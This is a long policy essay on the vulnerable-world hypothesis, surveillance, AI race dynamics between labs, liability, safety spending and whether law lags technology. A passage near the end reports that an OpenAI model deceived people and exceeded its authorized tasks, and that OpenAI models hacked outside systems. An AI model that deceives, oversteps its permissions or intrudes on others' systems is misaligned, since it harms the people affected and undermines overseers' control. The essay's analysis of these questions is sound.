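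Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. The range covers about four factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only in the narrow band where the original number could devastate civilization and half of them could not. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the band is a small part of the range:

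0.3 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.075, or 7.5%

Better morals would do little against Type 2b vulnerabilities unless people became much more willing to make sacrifices. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person a share of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a gain of less than 1% might tempt half of humanity. If people became twice as altruistic and resisted any gain up to 2%, the change would avert disaster only if the gain was between 1% and 2%.

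Better morals are more likely to help with Type 2a, because only a handful of governments hold the power. The possibility of a safe first strike would be far less alarming if rival nuclear states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Similarly, screening can help while only a few laboratories can use a new and dangerous biological technique.

Moral improvement could also work indirectly. Bostrom notes, citing Persson and Savulescu, that if many people became slightly more benevolent, they might support stronger institutions, which could then stop the few who had not improved. This seems the best argument for moral enhancement in a vulnerable world, but it means that most of the protection would come from the institutions.

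### Surveillance, world government and tyranny

Bostrom thinks protecting civilization against most black balls would require two changes, neither of which would be enough alone. States would have to become extremely good at stopping individuals, such as someone with a bomb made of glass and metal, before they act. The world would also need an authority able to settle the most dangerous disputes between states, because policing individuals would not stop two governments from attacking each other.

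Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output. He chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers how else a government might use the system.

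It may not be possible to wait for a clear threat before building a surveillance system, because the system would take years to build and a black ball might come from a newly published paper, leaving only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", available to any ruler who wanted it. As a partial safeguard, using the system could require permission from each of several independent bodies. He concludes that the possibility of a black ball counts in favor of building the system, but not that the world should build it.

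*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on Bostrom's paper, argues that a world government with total surveillance could be as deadly as the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. States have committed many of history's worst mass killings against their own people. Under the Khmer Rouge, for example, about a fifth of Cambodia's population died. A world government would need to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reasons to hunt down dissenters and blame unpopular minorities for its failures. No rival state would remain to shelter the victims or offer a better example.

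Bostrom's own categories support this objection. He notes that a centralized AI police force might remove the risk of revolt that now discourages rulers from killing their own people, which would be a Type 2a vulnerability. He hopes automation would also make such killing less tempting, because a rich ruler could afford to keep everyone comfortable. But rulers have often persecuted people for reasons other than money.

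Persson and Savulescu also accept a loss of privacy. A review of their book *Unfit for the Future* on Kaj Sotala's website criticizes them for dismissing any moral right to privacy in four pages. It points out that privacy protects harmless people from discrimination, and that people who are constantly watched might censor themselves until even ordinary behavior looked suspicious.

The critical essay favors faster innovation, on the grounds that dangerous technologies have technological antidotes. Vaccines and better protective equipment could make a biological attack fail even if no one was watching the attacker. But the essay assumes that every black ball has an antidote and that someone can find it in time. Bostrom doubts that adequate protection against nuclear weapons will ever be possible. If he is right, faster innovation could simply bring the next such weapon sooner.

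Whether global surveillance would make the world safer depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose it cut the yearly chance of devastation from 1% to 0.1%. It would still make the world less safe if it added more than 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an equally terrible tyranny. A tyranny that controlled the whole world might also last much longer than one that existed alongside other states.

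More limited measures would carry less of this danger. Bostrom suggests beginning with background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of key biological equipment, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. In the formula, these measures reduce *N* instead of *p*. With the original figures, cutting the number of able people from a million to a thousand would lower the yearly risk from 63% to 0.1% without changing human nature. These measures would fail against a weapon made from materials that everyone owns, the case that leads Bostrom to consider the Panopticon. Nobody has found such a weapon, so the evidence for now favors the limited measures over a system that would give a few people power over everyone else.

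## Whether economic incentives favor capability over safety

In Nick Bostrom's example, a developer launches an unsafe AI for fear of a more reckless rival. A developer need not be wicked to do this. Three mechanisms could push a company to favor capability over safety in this way, and a company can face any one of them without the others.

- Harm falls on outsiders. This is the externality in Amodei's example of Anthropic's classifiers.
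- Companies race for a prize, such as a dominant share of the market, that tends to go to whoever arrives first. Time spent on safety then lowers a company's chance of winning, even if no outsider would get hurt.
- Rivals use safety knowledge for free. A company that pays to discover a safer way of training models gets only part of the benefit once everyone copies it.

The remedies differ too. Liability or a tax makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, a rule that binds everyone can slow a race, and public money can pay for research that no company would fund alone.

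### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be fast or careful. (The figures are invented.) If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each fast lab adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each lab 100 and the rest of society 2,000.

A fast lab with a careful rival can expect:

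0.8 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 78

The same arithmetic gives a lab's expected result in the other cases.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 50 | 18 |
| Lab is fast | 78 | 46 |

Being fast earns a lab 28 more whatever its rival does, so both labs choose it. Each ends up with 46, but would have had 50 if both had been careful. With two fast labs the chance of disaster is 4%, which gives the rest of society an expected loss of 80, compared with 8 for the two labs combined.

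The labs race for the prize, and the harm to outsiders makes the race worse but doesn't cause it. If a disaster did no harm to outsiders, the labs would still race and still end up with 46. A lab without a rival would win the prize at either speed, so it would have no reason to hurry. But if finishing early earned it even 5 more, it would choose to be fast, because its own expected loss would be only 2, even though outsiders' expected loss would be 40.

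Labs can also underinvest in safety knowledge because others can use it for free. Suppose both labs are fast, and either could spend 3 to develop a method that halves the risk from both. The method would save each lab 2 and benefit outsiders by 40. The labs' combined savings of 4 would exceed the cost, but neither would pay for the method alone, and each would prefer to wait for the other to develop it.

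The result depends on how much speed helps a lab win. If a fast lab beat a careful one less than 52% of the time, the expected gain from racing would be smaller than the added expected loss, and both labs would be careful. The game also leaves out any public benefit from getting the technology sooner. Each fast lab leaves everyone together 44 worse off, so racing would be worthwhile overall if each fast lab brought benefits greater than that.

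### What liability would have to cover

Being fast raises a lab's expected prize by 30 and adds 2 points of disaster risk. To remove the incentive, a disaster would have to cost the lab an amount *L* that cancels the gain:

0.02 × *L* = 30, so *L* = 1,500

To deter the lab, its total loss would have to be at least 1,500, which is 15 times the prize. The lab already stands to lose 100, so a court would have to add at least 1,400. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so once a judgment is large enough to bankrupt the lab, a larger one would not deter it any more.

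In theory, full liability would work. The harm to society is 2,000, so a lab that expected to pay for every disaster it caused would choose to be careful. But a court might be unable to tell whose system was responsible. If it split the damages equally, a disaster would cost each lab 1,100, including the lab's own loss. Being fast would then add 22 to a lab's expected costs, less than the 30 it would add to its expected prize.

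Charging the lab before any disaster avoids the problem of bankruptcy. A fee of slightly more than 28 for being fast would be enough, and a lab could afford it. Compulsory insurance would have a similar effect, since a fair premium for a fast lab would be 40. Both methods require someone who can tell a fast lab from a careful one, and the insurer would also need 2,000 in reserve. The US Congress faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power in 1957. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so Congress capped the industry's liability while requiring operators to carry some financial protection.

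This supports Amodei and Mowshowitz's shared view that liability is useful but not enough by itself. It works best for harms that a company could survive paying for. It is also limited by national borders. Tan's *The Suicide Region* studies what private liability it would take to halt a race between the United States and China, but a court that could make an American company pay might have no power over a Chinese one.

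### Formal models of the race

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams with different levels of skill each choose how careful to be. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. A disaster is more likely when the winner is less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger. The danger is smaller when skill counts for much more than risk-taking, because a strong team can then be careful without falling behind. Less obviously, the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

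*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

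In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why a firm might rationally join an AI race that could end in catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it had joined, so it may as well join and hope to win. This could explain why some company heads warn about AI while investing billions in it. It also means a company may sincerely want industry-wide rules, because they would free it from having to match its rivals.

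Limiting computing power does not always help in this model. When there are only a few firms, giving each more resources can lower the risk, because they use some of the extra for safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. One lab wins the commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

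Gan compares this race with a common rule, a single research share for every lab that maximizes their combined value.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
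| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, and the unlimited common rule takes 69 months. A lab that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm, because in their model competitors should slow down too if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small act of restraint, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of each lab's value.

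To explain the gap between racing and the common rule, Gan asks how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. With *N* labs, the delay must lower the cumulative hazard, which for small values is close to the chance of catastrophe, by at least:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience, *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan's figures are 3 labs, 0.25%, 7.5% and one half:

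3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Under the common rule, labs accept any delay that lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%. This threshold is just the discount rate, because someone will win the prize whatever the date. A racing lab requires a reduction of at least 8.25%, which is 33 times as large. Of the 8-percentage-point difference, 0.5 points come from ignoring the danger to the other labs' stakes, and 7.5 come from competing for the prize.

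Those figures are weaker evidence about real companies than their precision suggests. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race that fast, but it doesn't show that they do. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap in catastrophe risk on average, down from 65%, and the danger that labs impose on one another accounts for the larger part.

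Open source would remove both forces in an ideal case. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Gan notes that in practice labs release findings late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. In the model, danger means loss of control, so it also leaves out the help that published findings would give to people planning an attack.

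### When rivals might slow down by themselves

Companies that can watch one another may not need a rule to restrain them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximizing firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety improves at a steady pace that neither firm controls. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

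If the danger is low, the two firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, the leader holds back to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. Both firms may prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead.

The dividing lines depend on how fast safety improves. In the simplest version, where the danger jumps to a fixed rate once AI gets ahead of safety, they are:

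(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

Suppose a firm's profits grow at rate *α* = 2 with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* = 1 with its rival's, and safety progresses at half the speed of the fastest possible AI progress (*g* = 0.5). Pacing, in which firms keep capability level with safety, then becomes possible at a hazard rate of 0.5, and unconditional racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, these thresholds drop to 0.1 and 0.2. The rates are per unit of the model's own time, so they do not translate into yearly risks. Faster safety research reduces the danger directly, and it also makes restraint more attractive because a firm that keeps level with safety gives up less growth.

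The result is less reassuring for the public, because the firms slow down to protect their own profits, and a risk that seems low to them may still be far too high for society. In the two-lab game, self-interest alone makes a lab careful only if each fast lab adds more than 30 percentage points of disaster risk. If each added 29 points, both labs would still be fast, and the chance of disaster would be 58%. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would hold back more easily if they also cared about losses to society.

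Hidden progress makes restraint harder. A company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so rivals may not notice that it has sped up until it has a large lead. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. Their teams choose how careful to be only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that speeds up by racing too, and fear of that response helps restrain both. The second setting seems closer to an industry whose companies release new models every few months.

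### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a joint safety pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

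Each company is to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord sets no penalties, though its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Its supporters disagree about how much it settles. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

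Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. Its audits could still reduce the risk by raising safety effort. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to only 53.6%, because labs would respond by raising their capability share from 50% to 75%. A common rule on speed, with the same 25% safety share, would lower the chance to 4.1%. Making the accord's four layers compulsory would not slow the race either, since a lab could comply with all of them at full speed.

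The prediction follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that the only way to slow down is to spend less on capability research. The model leaves out the possibility that an auditor could find a serious fault and delay a release. The accord might also help in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe, if it let companies see what their rivals were building in private. But it does not require anyone to publish audit results, so a company could still speed up without its competitors knowing.

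### How much safety would be worth paying for

Race models describe what companies will do, but not how much safety society should want. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats AI like any other danger to life. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

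How much of that to spend depends on how well the money works. Jones derives a rule in which *s* is the best share of GDP to spend each year:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

For a rough answer, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by a ten-thousandth of its size. Jones sets the risk at 1% and values a person's remaining life at about 180 years of average consumption.

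0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP

Jones's fuller model gives larger numbers. In its main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large. These figures give no weight to future generations.

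Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. On average, the best share to spend was slightly more than 8% of GDP. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports that the best share was zero in about a third of the cases, because the risk was negligible or spending did too little to reduce it. Spending at least 1% of GDP can be justified in most of the cases Jones considered. The model's weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody knows how much an extra billion dollars of safety research would reduce the risk.

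Jones's 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend on safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The available figures support this, though no public source gives a reliable total for either safety or capability spending. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, put its budget at about £66 million a year in 2025. Jones's figure is more than 3,000 times that. On the capability side, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Basu reports that OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026.

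These two figures do not give the ratio of capability to safety spending. The $400 billion includes data centers for ordinary cloud services, and the £66 million leaves out the companies' own safety work, whose cost they mostly do not report separately. Some spending also serves both purposes, such as research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably.

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received that much. This is consistent with the prediction that safety research loses out when it competes with products for the same chips, though a single case cannot establish how the industry behaves.

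### Where competition rewards safety

Competition can also encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Its example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking damages the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to pay for extra safety training.

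Competition gives the agencies more reason to invest in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than they would if they acted together to maximize the industry's profits. Gan's labs likewise spend too much on speed because each hopes to gain at its rivals' expense. Whether competition favors speed or safety depends on which one wins customers.

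Even in Tsoy's account, the company that supplies the model may invest too little in safety. Its safety training protects every agency that uses the model, but the company cannot charge them for the whole benefit. Minimum safety standards raise this investment, although very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy limits the model to everyday failures such as toxic replies and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. An agency's customers notice when its chatbot misleads them, but not when a model refuses to help a stranger design a virus. The finding is therefore good evidence against the claim that markets never reward safety, but it does little to address concerns about catastrophic risks.

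OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is harder for pessimists to explain, because a company in a simple race would have released it anyway. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more often and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

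Other events that week make the decision harder to interpret. Basu describes a New York Times report, published on 29 September, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". After such incidents, OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers, and any of these could have made caution the profitable choice.

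Customers would also dislike these faults. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and bank accounts does not want one that lies or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interest here was close to the public's. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that served its customers well and endangered only other people would be a stronger test of the company's incentives.

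## Whether law and institutions must fall behind

A government can change a company's incentives, but it has to act before the harm is done. Many people who worry about AI doubt that it can act in time, because technology changes faster than the law that governs it. This claim is called the pacing problem. The business writer Larry Downes gave a well-known version in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

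A 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to most technology regulation, lists three reasons law falls behind technology. New inventions build on one another, so capabilities keep growing. People adopt new tools quickly and then expect better ones. Governments have become less able to adapt.

### Speed and foresight

The same post discusses the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to change, its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are known, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change. The post calls this "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with more stress on its social causes.

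One of the two problems is about speed, and the other is about knowledge and dependence. A parliament that could pass and enforce any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still have had no reason to ban CFCs in 1935, decades before chemists discovered the danger. By the time they warned of it, refrigerators around the world depended on these gases, and an overnight ban would have been very costly.

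The reverse can happen too. In Ogburn's case of industrial accidents, American legislatures could see the harm but took decades to act.

Faster procedures, or agencies that can update their own rules, help with the pacing problem. They do much less for the Collingridge dilemma, which calls for better forecasts or technology that stays easy to change. A closed model stays easier to change than an open-weight one, so how a developer releases a model partly determines how soon it becomes hard to change.

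### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the strongest argument that law will fall behind AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster, and they expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

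To show what that would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a single decade. Scientists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, is over in little more than one:

13 × 24 ÷ 10 ≈ 31 hours

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, had less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks."

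The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people do not. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would happen sooner. They compare asymmetric acceleration to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Many institutions also keep fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and the meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. If technology moved ten times as fast, 15 days' notice would cover as much change as 150 days do now.

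This argument doesn't assume that officials are lazy or corrupt, so it applies to well-run governments too. But the missile crisis example speeds up some things that AI might not. People in Washington and Moscow would still have needed time to write, translate and argue over their messages. However, the Americans wanted to act before Soviet crews finished the missile sites in Cuba, so faster construction would have left Kennedy's advisers less time to think.

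MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect uneven progress, with mathematics and software speeding up more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Regulators might therefore keep up with new medicines but fall far behind new ways of attacking computers. AI advisers could help officials decide faster, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the speed of decisions.

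### Forecasts that were too slow

Lawmakers would not need to act as fast if they could predict how AI will progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred.

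| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
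| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Governments may not be able to fix this by consulting a different group of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. On the 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

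Todd's results are good evidence for the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, but they mostly concern what AI can do and how well it sells. Legislators also need to know how AI will affect people, which the forecasters predicted more accurately. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. The errors about capability also ran mostly in one direction, so a careful official could have allowed for them. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected company leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well, though a rule based on one period may fail in the next.

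### AI laws and model releases

The AI laws of the past five years show how large the delays have been in practice.

| Date | Legal step | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3 is ten months old |
| August 2023 | China's rules for generative AI take effect | ChatGPT is less than nine months old |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | GPT-4o is three months old |
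| August 2025 | The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315; the EU postpones its high-risk rules | Anthropic's Claude Mythos is already finding serious software flaws |
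| November 2026 | China promises faster AI legislation | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The European Union has the longest delay. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The main high-risk rules will begin more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them. The postponement lasts 16 months, while the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months.

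Slow procedure explains part of this. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. Companies also needed technical standards to know how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, the Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and several member countries had not yet named the bodies that would enforce the rules.

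But European institutions can move quickly when they want to. The Commission published the postponement on 19 November 2025, and it took effect about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The same law banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links this ban to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban applied from December 2026, within about a year of the scandal.

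Missing evidence is a weaker explanation for the European delay. People already knew in 2021 that software could discriminate against job applicants and borrowers, and the new law did not say that these harms had turned out to be minor. According to a text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Companies could have complied without the official standards, but at greater cost. Governments chose to spare them the expense, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release, presented the result as a step toward "a more competitive European Union".

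Critics from opposite sides also treat the postponement as a policy choice. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch called the plan a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy and warned that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowledge (Euronews, 2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU should have fixed the rules instead of only postponing them.

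Governors, presidents and the dates written into the laws caused more of the American delays than slow legislatures did. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, within about seven months in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it was based on too little evidence about how AI was developing. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. President Biden issued an executive order on AI eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, and President Trump revoked it.

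New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will require the developers it covers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Such delays are normal in most industries and give companies time to prepare, but AI developers may release several generations of models before the audits begin.

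China acted fastest on chatbots. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The regulator did not need a vote in the legislature, and it could build on an existing system for controlling online content. A general AI law has taken much longer. According to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation.

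This record supports the claim that AI law often falls behind, but not the claim that it must. Procedure was an obstacle when officials had to work out technical details. Many other delays came from people who could have acted sooner but decided that the cost to business was too high or that they did not yet know enough.

### The state's part in building AI

Some scholars reject the idea that law lags behind technology. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and the law at Harvard, calls this idea the "law-lag narrative". She argues that law affects technology long before anyone writes a safety rule. In *Law, Science, and Technology*, she gives patents and liability as examples, since they help determine which inventions people find worth making.

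Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm applied this idea to AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis in 2023. Governments had been publishing AI strategies since at least 2017, and many funded research or gave AI companies tax breaks. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Doezema and Frahm argue that politicians who say they are struggling to catch up are hiding their own part in the race, and that this keeps the public from debating whether governments should spend the money at all.

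Doezema and Frahm also dispute the common story that ChatGPT surprised European lawmakers and disrupted their plans. The Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose AI, which they attribute partly to lobbying by large technology companies. The EU's other institutions later added a chapter on such models. If Doezema and Frahm are right, lawmakers could have covered chatbots before ChatGPT existed but were persuaded not to.

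The same pattern may be starting with quantum technology. Anh Nguyen of the University of Amsterdam points out in an article for UTS, an Australian university (2026), that patents, export rules and government purchasing already affect who controls the technology, although it has no real market yet. These arrangements may be hard to undo by the time it matures.

This is a strong objection to the idea that technology advances without government involvement, but a weaker one to the warning about AI. A government can invest early and regulate late, which would widen the gap. Public research money is also now a small part of the total. The $140 million is less than 0.05% of what four large American technology companies spent on buildings and equipment in 2025, though governments still influence that spending through taxes, contracts and copyright law.

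### Old laws and hasty new ones

Lawmakers may also have less catching up to do than the pacing problem suggests. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general laws on fraud, contracts, injury and crime already cover most of what people do with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to cheat a pensioner has committed fraud, without any new AI law. Regulators can also apply existing law quickly. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI made changes.

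Dickinson thinks new technology tends to provoke wonder, then fear, then bad legislation. Lawmakers who act early have to guess how the technology will develop, and large companies are well placed to influence the rules. Small competitors may not be able to afford to comply. Dickinson's example is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms check their users' ages. Bluesky, a small platform, then stopped operating in the state.

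His main example of a law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to stop hackers from breaking into government and financial computers, and ten years later extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The law also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and once office computers were common, this could be read to cover an employee who checked her personal email against company policy. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law by six votes to three. It held that a police officer had not broken the law by searching a license plate database for private reasons, because he was allowed to use the database.

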